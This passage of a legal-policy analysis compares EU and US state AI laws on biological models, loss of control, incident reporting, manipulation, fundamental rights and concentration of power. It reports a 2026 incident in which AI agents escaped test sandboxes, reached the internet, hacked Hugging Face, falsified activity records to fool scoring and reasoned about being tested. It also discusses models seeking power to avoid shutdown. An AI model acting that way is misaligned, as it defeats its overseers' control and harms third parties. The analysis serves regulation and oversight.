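Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to designate ESM3, and that it revise its guidelines to match. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. Another option is to put biological models on the EU's export control list, though that wouldn't prevent misuse inside the EU. Designation would be the quickest remedy, but ESM3's provider could challenge the Commission's reading in court. An amendment would take longer but be much harder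 to dispute.

California's law excludes ESM3 more clearly, because even 10^24 operations is only a hundredth of its threshold. If ESM3 is too specialised to be a foundation model, it counts as a "source other than a foundation model". The developer of a frontier chatbot could then argue that a protein design from its chatbot is public information, and so outside the law, because anyone can get a similar one from ESM3.

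The laws cover part of the risk indirectly, through general-purpose models that help people use specialised ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language models that operate biological models for experts and beginners. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether these agents can recreate tools that developers have kept private. The Code lists access to other AI models as a source of risk, so a chatbot's provider should consider what a user could do with the chatbot and ESM3 together. In California, harm from this combination can count if the chatbot materially contributes to it. But if a trained biologist uses ESM3 without a chatbot, neither law clearly requires anyone to have assessed the risk.

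## How is loss of control defined?

The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as a state in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's law covers a model's act of evading control, but only if mass harm could follow. New York and Illinois use California's wording. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The event fits parts of both definitions, but California's emergency office said OpenAI did not have to report it.

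### A state, an act or a tendency

The Code by Samwald and colleagues covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. Under the Code, the risk "may" emerge from misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what people intend or value), or from a model reasoning about itself, copying or improving itself, acting deceptively, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power for itself, or creating or improving other AI on its own. Because of the word "may", other causes can count too, such as a faulty off switch.

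The Code doesn't define "reliably". A model that obeys 99.999% of instructions to stop would still ignore 100 a day if users gave it 10 million. The AI Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, suggests that a model running a power grid should meet a stricter standard than one writing advertisements.

The Code also doesn't specify which humans must keep control. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down other people's copies. Each of those people can still shut down their own copy, so under a literal reading of the Code, "humans" have not lost the ability to shut down the model.

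AGORA's copy of California's statute uses the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". "Evading" suggests that the model does something to escape. Suppose a software fault disables the off switch of a model that runs a chemical plant, and the model keeps following its normal instructions until 60 workers are seriously injured. The Code's definition applies because the operators couldn't shut the model down, but the model arguably didn't evade their control.

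The words "or user" create a different problem, because developers and users can want opposite things. A model that refuses to help a user poison a water supply is outside the user's control because it remains under the developer's. This rarely matters, since a refusal seldom causes mass harm. The conflict matters more when a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, so that it obeys the user but no longer the developer. The state could argue that such a model is "evading" its developer's control. That reading would extend the definition of loss of control to many cyberattacks that the law's cyberattack clause doesn't cover because a person supervised them. The developer could reply that the criminal evaded its control and the model merely followed instructions. That reply seems stronger, because the statute requires the model to do the evading.

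| Situation | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| A model would resist shutdown, but nobody has tried to shut it down | Covered | Covered only if it could foreseeably evade control and cause mass harm |
| A model escapes its restrictions for an hour before staff stop it | Arguably covered | Covered only if mass harm could follow |
| A fault disables the off switch | Covered | Probably not covered |
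| A model obeys a criminal against its developer's rules | Doubtful, if people can still stop it | Doubtful, even if mass harm could follow |

Neither definition treats a model's tendency to misbehave as the risk itself. The Code lists tendencies as sources of risk, including acting without regard to the law and "colluding" with other AI models. It lists capabilities separately, including the capability to evade human oversight. A simple formula shows why both matter:

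chance of evasion per task = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

If a model tries to evade control in one of every 10,000 tasks and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, it evades control about once in every 50,000 tasks. A company that runs 5 million tasks a week should then expect about 100 evasions a week. Better training can reduce how often the model tries, and better security can reduce how often it succeeds.

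### Crimes without human supervision

Evading control overlaps with another category of risk in California's law, which covers unsupervised cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A model can do these things without evading anyone, for instance if a user gives it a broad goal and leaves. It can also evade control without doing any of them.

The comparison with a human is hard to apply because crimes such as theft usually depend on intent. Suppose an unsupervised model misreads an instruction and moves $1.5 billion out of other people's bank accounts. A clerk who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of theft, so the developer could argue that the model's conduct would not be theft either.

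The statute doesn't settle whether a model's intentions matter. It refers only to "conduct", which gives the state some basis for considering the model's actions alone. Requiring proof of a machine's intentions would make the clause very difficult to use, but ignoring intention altogether would treat some accidents as theft.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and placed the agents in separate "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers without internet access.

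According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions by using an internal service for installing software to exchange messages and reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. No human told the models to attack Hugging Face. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

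The technical report from OpenAI gives the main dates:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test and advised that stopping the run wasn't required.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the software service offline. It resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and built a new message board.
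- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Over the whole intrusion, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network. The next day it connected this to Hugging Face and began containing it.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

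Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its systems before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

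### Was it a loss of control?

Under the Code, OpenAI had at least partly lost the ability to direct its models. It had designed the sandboxes to keep agents apart and offline, but the agents defeated both restrictions, and did so again after OpenAI repaired the service. Some agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI's control could fairly be called unreliable, because the same restrictions and training worked in some runs and failed in others.

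OpenAI could still shut the models down, since it stopped the tests in July and later deactivated the research model. But from 8 to 19 July, its leaders didn't know they had a reason to act. Being able to shut a model down "reliably" should include noticing a problem in time to prevent serious damage. A provider could reasonably object that this turns every monitoring failure into a loss of control, but that objection doesn't address the failure to direct the agents.

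It is harder to argue that a systemic risk fully materialised, because the AI Act requires a significant impact on the Union market and the known damage was limited. If the agents had altered popular models on Hugging Face, the harm could have spread to every company that downloaded them. The intrusion is closer to what the Code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must take near misses into account when they next look for systemic risks.

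Others have described it similarly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, called it a warning shot on two of the Code's four risks, according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that experts saw both a loss-of-control risk and a cyberattack risk.

The Commission also seems to use the term for events without mass harm. After a separate incident involving OpenAI agents and a German website, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have seen many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). His remark is not a legally authoritative interpretation of the Act.

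Under California's law, the intrusion fits two of the routes to catastrophic risk, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human supervised. But there is no report of anyone being hurt, or of losses close to $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk materialised. OpenAI must still consider what the same behaviour could do elsewhere, since agents that broke into a software company to pass a test might also break into a hospital network.

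### Was OpenAI required to report it?

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The statute recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
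4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The law does not define "loss of control", the term it uses for the third kind. The legislature used "evading" elsewhere, so "loss of control" may be broader and include faults like the broken off switch. One injury is enough for the third kind, whereas a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people or $1 billion.

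*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published soon after OpenAI's disclosure, concluded that only the fourth kind could apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. For each of that kind's conditions, the paper found it uncertain whether the intrusion met it. The paper also notes that the New York and Illinois laws define the term the same way, although neither was in force in July.

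The first condition is deception. Breaking through a restriction isn't necessarily deceptive, and Arnold and Llerena didn't yet know whether the agents had hidden their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later strengthened the case for deception by showing that some agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records. The agents did this to fool the test's scoring system, however, so OpenAI could argue that they were cheating on a test and not subverting its "controls or monitoring". The state could answer that a system for checking how an agent reached its answer is a form of monitoring.

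The statute's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking skills and wasn't designed to find out whether models would deceive their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's view that the exception arguably doesn't apply is more convincing.

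They consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the actual harm fell far short of the statutory thresholds. The statute doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied that capabilities seen in simulations also apply in the real world, so the state could reasonably argue that the known risk had grown. That argument would still be difficult to make, because almost any improvement in a model's hacking skills could meet such a loose test.

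California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The findings about falsified records came out 16 days later. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

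Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the Act's definition, an AI system's failure is a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to a serious outcome (summarised in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission's draft guidance on that definition covers high-risk systems and, according to Freshfields, doesn't address Article 55.

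In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the intrusion probably falls outside the EU duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. This argument is strong for the unreleased research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't a prototype awaiting release. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data into a public dataset. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not claim that the July tests took place before its release. OpenAI could still argue that GPT-5.6 Sol's own part in the intrusion didn't cause a serious enough outcome.

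OpenAI told the Commission about its role in the intrusion before disclosing that role publicly, according to officials quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. It later filed a formal incident report about the German website, where its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts while passing messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the company was meeting. The filing therefore doesn't show that the Act requires developers to report misbehaviour without demonstrated harm.

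### Risks from internal use

Developers often use a model internally before selling it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Such models may be more capable than any on the market and may run with fewer safeguards. Developers can also use them to build the next generation of models.

California's law expressly requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable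 schedule.

These duties fit the Hugging Face intrusion better than the reporting duty does, because they apply even if no harm has occurred. But the statute doesn't define "internal use", and OpenAI could classify a test as development rather than internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers development, so the company would still have to assess the danger under its framework, but it might not have to include that assessment in its quarterly summary.

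The summaries are confidential, and the statute restricts access to staff who need to see them. The statute expressly lets the state share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because internal assessments may contain the most important information for national security. They also warn that a company has a reason to assess less if reporting depends on an assessment with no required minimum content.

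It is less clear whether EU law covers internal use, which Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls an open question. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If a company's staff in Dublin use an unreleased model through an internal coding tool, the company has arguably put that tool into service. The main difficulty is that Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, which Article 2 mentions only when a provider places them on the market. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

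Apollo Research reads the testing exemption in Article 2(8) as ending when deployment begins, whether inside or outside the company. On this reading, everyday work by an unreleased coding agent could fall under the Act, but a test before any deployment would not. OpenAI's research model would probably remain exempt unless staff had already used it for their work.

The Code goes somewhat further for signatories, whose frameworks must take into account the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. Its security rules also treat a model as a possible insider threat and require safeguards against a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. But the Code can't bring more models under the Act.

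### Testing for a tendency

One successful attempt proves that a model has a capability, but a tendency is harder to measure because a model may misbehave rarely or only in certain circumstances. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule (3 ÷ 1,000, at 95% confidence). Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. At a rate of 0.3%, 90 out of 30,000 agents would misbehave.

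That calculation assumes the test resembles real use. After the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A reassuring result from the public product may therefore be poor evidence of how the same model would behave in a research laboratory. Signatories of the Code must also assess versions with few or no safeguards.

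Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the July incident, many agents reasoned about how OpenAI would score them, and some continued the attack because they had misunderstood the scoring. The Code addresses part of this problem by including in its definition of deception a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, and by requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk.

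California has no comparable rule on test methods. It requires developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous "capabilities", but that requirement doesn't mention a model's tendencies. California covers tendencies mainly by requiring developers to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

The exception for evaluations lets developers test for deception without reporting every time a model deceives them. But it can also affect whether later deception gets reported. If a model deceives researchers in a test designed to provoke deception, and does the same thing six months later during ordinary work, the exception doesn't cover the second event. The developer could still argue that it already knew about the danger from the test, so the second event didn't demonstrate any increase in risk.

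## Must developers assess manipulation and harm to fundamental rights?

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. They must also consider harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, but must assess it in full only if they conclude it is a systemic risk. Negotiators of the AI Act, the Code's drafters and civil society groups disagree about whether the Act itself requires more. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois list neither kind of harm.

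### What counts as harmful manipulation

The Code by Samwald and colleagues defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting and be aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". This is the only one of the four specified risks whose definition mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights.

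The Code doesn't define "strategic", but the word ordinarily suggests that someone is pursuing a goal. If a political consultant uses a model to send a rival party's supporters the wrong election date, the distortion is clearly strategic. A chatbot might also give 300,000 voters the wrong date because of an error in its training data. The result may be serious, but nobody planned it, so a signatory would have to identify that risk through the Code's open search for other risks.

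The definition doesn't specify who must do the distorting, so it could also cover the model's own provider. A chatbot that its provider has secretly slanted towards one party would fit the Code's wording, although few companies are likely to list their own intentions as a risk. In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act warned Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, of the consequences if providers adopted more extreme political positions or made election manipulation easier (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025).

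A single target is enough if that person makes high-stakes decisions. A model that helps someone deceive a central bank governor about the state of a large bank would qualify. A campaign to mislead the 4,000 residents of a small town before a vote on a new road probably wouldn't, because the population isn't large and the residents aren't high-stakes decision-makers in the usual sense. The Code gives no figure for "large", so providers have to decide for themselves whether a city of 200,000 counts.

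### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The Code lists persuasion as one of the methods of manipulation, so a provider can't exclude a risk merely by showing that the model never lies. Whether influence is harmful or ordinary argument therefore has to depend on whether it counts as "distortion".

If a health ministry's chatbot convinces two million people to get vaccinated by giving them accurate evidence, it changes their beliefs without distorting them. If it invents a medical study, it deceives them, and the distortion is easy to see. A chatbot can also mislead people using only true statements. For example, it might tell worried parents about every recorded side effect of a vaccine but never mention the disease the vaccine prevents, leaving them with a badly mistaken view of the risks.

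Article 5 of the AI Act offers some help with the third case. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if significant harm is likely to follow. By that standard, one-sided facts can distort a decision, especially if users have reason to think the chatbot is impartial. But the Code's definition doesn't refer to Article 5, so a provider that uses this test is relying on an analogy.

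The two rules also differ in scope. The ban, which European Commission guidance lists first among nine prohibited practices, covers AI systems and can protect a single victim. The Code concerns what a model could enable on a large scale, including actions by people who do not intend to obey the ban.

Under the Code, manipulation doesn't have to be concealed, but concealment makes it more serious. The definition covers manipulation "particularly" in long conversations and in situations where people are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. But a user who knows that a chatbot is a machine may still not know that somebody has paid to influence its answers.

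### What persuasion experiments measure

Two large studies from 2025 tested how well AI models change people's minds about politics. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or the 2023 model GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's personal details, such as age and political affiliation.

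When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than against a human, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 161%. If the chance with a human were 50%, GPT-4 would raise it to about 64%. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the models' effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. A 51% increase would turn an average shift in opinion of 10 points into one of about 15. Personalisation and model size had smaller effects.

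Both studies measured persuasion, which is only part of what the Code's definition requires. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to measuring distortion, because they also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how many participants came to believe something false.

The participants had also agreed to discuss the issue, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation. They reported opinions rather than casting votes. Small effects can still matter in a close election. If the margin is 150,000 votes and a campaign reaches five million voters, it can change the result by moving just over 75,000 of them, or 1.5%, from the leading candidate to the other. An assessment therefore has to estimate how persuasive the model is, how many people a campaign could reach, and how many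 of them would listen.

Neither study tested models from late 2026, so a provider can't use them to show that its newest model is safe.

The finding about model size also complicates the legal argument over fundamental rights. If training for persuasion matters more than size, a small model with the right training might persuade people about as well as a frontier model. A company that hasn't signed the Code could then argue that manipulation isn't "specific to" the most advanced models, if that phrase is read as comparing levels of risk. Signatories can't use this argument because manipulation is on their fixed list.

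If small models can manipulate people nearly as well as large ones, the drafters' decision to keep manipulation on that list but not discrimination is also harder to justify. The best defence is that a real influence campaign involves more than conversation. A frontier model may be able to run thousands of false accounts for months, adjust its messages as news breaks and avoid detection. Smaller models may do these things badly.

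### Two readings of the duty on fundamental rights

Both Article 3(65) of the AI Act and the Code's five types of risk include fundamental rights, but none of the four specified risks is about rights as such. Hacker and colleagues call this the Code's "fundamental rights gap". They see it as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention for harms already happening.

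On the narrow reading, a provider must assess threats to rights only if they come from frontier capabilities. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter took this view of systemic risk in general in a July 2025 statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly concerned that the Act would soon cover hundreds of models instead of the 5 to 15 providers they had in mind. But the same limit would let a provider drop discrimination from its assessment if its new model were no more biased than older ones.

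Benifei and colleagues defend a wide reading of the Act. They argue that a model's capabilities and reach determine only whether the systemic-risk rules apply to it, and that a provider subject to those rules must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, without a further test of severity or significance. They say the Code's drafters confused the criteria for choosing models with the risks those models pose, and that the legislature never meant to make assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary.

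Their account is good evidence of what some negotiators intended, but it fits the enacted text poorly. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are part of both the definition of systemic risk and the rule for classifying models. The wide reading makes those words almost redundant. In their letter, the negotiators quote the parts of the definition about reach and negative effects but do not address that phrase. They also treat systemic risks as inherently significant, whereas the Act requires a significant impact on the Union market.

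The chairs' narrow reading doesn't exclude all risks to rights, though. CDT, the digital rights group, cites research on African American English which found that larger models understood the dialect better, but that greater size could also make them more prejudiced against it. If that pattern holds for current models, it is a risk to rights that grows with capability, so even the narrow reading could cover it. A provider would have to test its own model to know whether it has this problem.

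The strongest legal point in the negotiators' letter is the Court of Justice's rule that the essential elements of a law must be in the law itself. A voluntary code therefore can't narrow Article 55. If a frontier model's bias meets every condition in Article 3(65), the model's provider must assess that bias even though discrimination isn't on the Code's fixed list.

### What difference the fixed list makes

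A signatory that decides a threat to rights isn't systemic can stop assessing it. The Code generally requires independent evaluators to test models for the systemic risks that a signatory has identified, so a company that leaves out discrimination has no duty under the Code to let outsiders test for it. Civil society groups objected to this limit in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter about the third draft. They added that leaving rights off the list could mislead providers about their duties under the Act.

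CDT points to an inconsistency between the rules on assessing risks and those on reporting incidents. The serious incidents that providers must report include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a case of mass discrimination even though it had lawfully decided not to assess that risk. A law can consistently require providers to report harms they didn't have to predict, but the reporting rule suggests that the legislature considered violations of rights relevant to these models.

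Some campaigners were more satisfied with the final Code, which strengthened the wording on rights after the protests over the third draft. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, called the final version a significant step towards building fundamental rights into the governance of general-purpose AI. Hacker and colleagues, however, still consider it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will look beyond the four specified risks in practice.

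### The Commission's statement of July 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission described the duties more broadly than the Code's fixed list would suggest. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) refers to "additional obligations to address risks of large-scale harm" for providers of the most advanced models, and introduces five examples with "such as". Four match the Code's specified risks, and the fifth is "threats to fundamental rights".

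The statement supports the view that Article 55 covers fundamental rights. The Commission mentioned these rights alongside weapons and cyberattacks and didn't say that other laws deal with them better. It also didn't include the limit that the Code's chairs had asked for a year earlier.

But the statement doesn't show that the Commission has adopted the wide reading. It mentions "risks of large-scale harm", so an isolated violation of someone's rights isn't enough. It gives examples after "such as" but doesn't explain when a threat to rights becomes a systemic risk. A supporter of the narrow reading could accept the statement and still argue that only threats specific to frontier capabilities count.

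A press statement also can't change the Act or the Code's fixed list, and one sentence in it hardly counts as the AI Office guidance that signatories must follow. But a provider that ignored fundamental rights completely would still struggle to defend that choice, because the authority that can fine it has publicly named harm to those rights as a relevant risk.

### The case for leaving rights to other laws

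The third draft justified its shorter list partly by pointing to other EU laws. Companies already have to protect personal data, employers may not discriminate, and the AI Act has detailed rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Making a model's provider assess the same harms could duplicate this work and distract from dangers that no other law covers.

CDT reviewed the laws the drafters had named and found gaps in each. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' core services, contains no duty to assess harm to fundamental rights. The General Data Protection Regulation protects personal data, but how it applies to an AI model often depends on whether the model contains such data, which the European Data Protection Board wants authorities to decide case by case. The AI Act's rules on recruitment and similar uses apply to finished systems, and many products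 built on a frontier model aren't in a regulated category.

Overlap with other laws is also normal under the AI Act. Computer crime is already illegal, for example, but providers must still assess cyberattack risks. If another law covers a problem, that is a reason to coordinate the assessments, but it doesn't mean anyone will check the model for that problem.

A second argument is that testing a model on its own does not predict discrimination well. Suppose a model scores CVs with foreign-sounding names 68 out of 100 on average, and otherwise identical CVs 70. An employer that interviews everyone above 50 may treat both groups almost equally, while one that interviews only the top 10 of 2,000 applicants may exclude almost everyone with a foreign-sounding name. The model's provider sees the two-point difference but not how each employer uses the scores.

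The joint civil society letter replies that harm to rights arises in the model as well as in the product, because it depends on how developers train and adjust the model. It cites a list of hazards for general-purpose models from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that providers can identify such problems. This is partly convincing. A list of hazards doesn't predict how many people will lose a job offer, but a two-point gap is still worth finding before 2,000 firms build on the model. The harm from manipulation is similarly hard to predict, because it depends heavily on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

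Supporters of the shorter list also argued that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a Code close to those frameworks would be easier to follow. According to the civil society letter, all but one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Existing practice can show which assessments are feasible, but it is a poor guide to what a law requires, particularly when the law is meant to change that practice.

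### Three other EU duties

EU law has three other assessment duties that can cover some of the same harms. They apply to different organisations and at different points in a product's life.

| Duty | Who must assess | What they look for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights | Harms that weaker models cause just as easily |
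| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Risks to health, safety and rights that better design or technical information can reduce | Products outside the high-risk categories |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private organisations that use high-risk systems | Effects on the rights of the people the system will affect | Most private companies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content, harm to rights, elections and well-being | Models outside such services |

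Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as CV-sorting software, to manage risks throughout the system's life. This duty covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. CDT concludes that it won't cover risks from the underlying model, because redesigning the software is unlikely to change the model.

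That claim is too strong, because the software firm could remove names from CVs before the model sees them, compare the scores of similar candidates or switch to another model. But if the training data causes the problem, the firm can only reduce the effects, and every other firm using the model has to discover the problem for itself.

Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using them. A city council that uses AI to decide on housing benefit has to consider who could be harmed and how staff will supervise the decisions, but a private manufacturer that uses AI to sort job applications generally doesn't have to do an assessment. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so for now neither article covers what the Code leaves out.

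The Digital Services Act already applies. As Hacker and colleagues explain, Article 34 sets out four categories of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical or mental well-being

These categories are in some ways wider than harmful manipulation under the Code. If a very large search engine's AI answers give voters the wrong election date by mistake, the company must consider the effect on the election, even if no one acted strategically.

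In January 2026 the Commission used this law to open a formal investigation into X over sexual images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission could do this because the images appeared on a very large platform. Article 34 doesn't apply if a company offers the same model only through small apps.

The two laws overlap when a model is built into a very large platform or search engine. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, the Act's corresponding duties should then be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together, since a recommendation algorithm can spread one harmful output to millions of people. According to CDT, the first platform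 assessments focused more on what users post than on how the services work.

An example shows what the separate duties can miss. Suppose a frontier model gives worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect, and four organisations use it:

- A city council uses software built on the model to decide on housing benefit. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software's maker must manage the risk under Article 9 and the council must assess it under Article 27.
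- A private recruiter uses the model to sort CVs. The maker of its software has duties under Article 9, but the recruiter has none under Article 27.
- A social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU offers the model as an assistant. It must consider the effect on users' rights under Article 34.
- A start-up uses the model in an app that advises tenants on their rights. None of the three duties applies.

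Each organisation that does look will see only its own product. The model's provider is best placed to find the common cause, but whether Article 55 requires it to investigate further depends on the meaning of the disputed words "specific to".

### What US state laws leave out

The definition of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws includes neither manipulation nor harm to fundamental rights. If false messages from a frontier model persuaded 200,000 people not to vote, the messages could change the result of an election without killing anyone or damaging any property. These laws wouldn't require a developer to assess that risk.

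Manipulation can still matter if it leads to a harm that the laws list. An unsupervised model might trick a bank's staff into transferring more than $1 billion in one incident, which could count as theft by false pretence. A model might also deceive its developer to escape control and then injure more than 50 people. The developer has to assess the risk of these harms, and the model's ability to manipulate people is relevant only because it makes these harms more likely.

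## Does any law require developers to assess concentration of power?

No law names concentration of power as a risk developers must assess. The EU's Code of Practice gives it as an example, so signatories have to consider it, but they must assess it in full only if they find it is a systemic risk. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't mention it, and they exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

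### What the Code requires

The Code by Samwald and colleagues includes "risks from concentration of power" among the examples for its open search, but doesn't define the phrase.

The Code refers to risks "from" concentration of power, while many of its other examples are risks "to" something, such as privacy or democratic processes. A provider therefore has to work out what harm concentration of power could lead to. A large market share isn't enough by itself. The harm might be that hospitals lose a service they can't replace, or that a government cancels elections.

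The phrase can mean at least three things:

| Meaning | Example | Closest match in the EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms dominate the market | Most hospital software depends on one company's model | Economic security; critical sectors | Outside the definition |
| People use AI to seize political power | A president governs through AI systems after officials refuse unlawful orders | Democratic processes; public security | Inside only if mass harm could follow by a listed route |
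| A model seeks power for itself | A model acquires money and computers so that nobody can shut it down | Loss of control | Inside if the model could evade control and cause mass harm |

Signatories must always assess power-seeking by a model, because the Code lists it as a possible cause of loss of control, one of the four specified risks. Whether they must also assess market dominance and political takeovers depends mostly on what they find in the open search.

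### Market dominance

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, uses "power concentration" in the economic sense. It argues that AI development needs computing power, data and infrastructure on a scale that keeps others out, and that the companies with the most influence have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. Economic power can therefore turn into political influence without anyone breaking the law.

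Dominance can clearly affect the Union market and spread through the value chain, but it is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose the software in 400 hospitals runs on one frontier model, and its provider triples the price. If the hospitals' suppliers can switch to an older model within a month without losing anything, their dependence has little to do with frontier capabilities. The provider has a much weaker case for leaving the risk out of its assessment if no older model is accurate enough.

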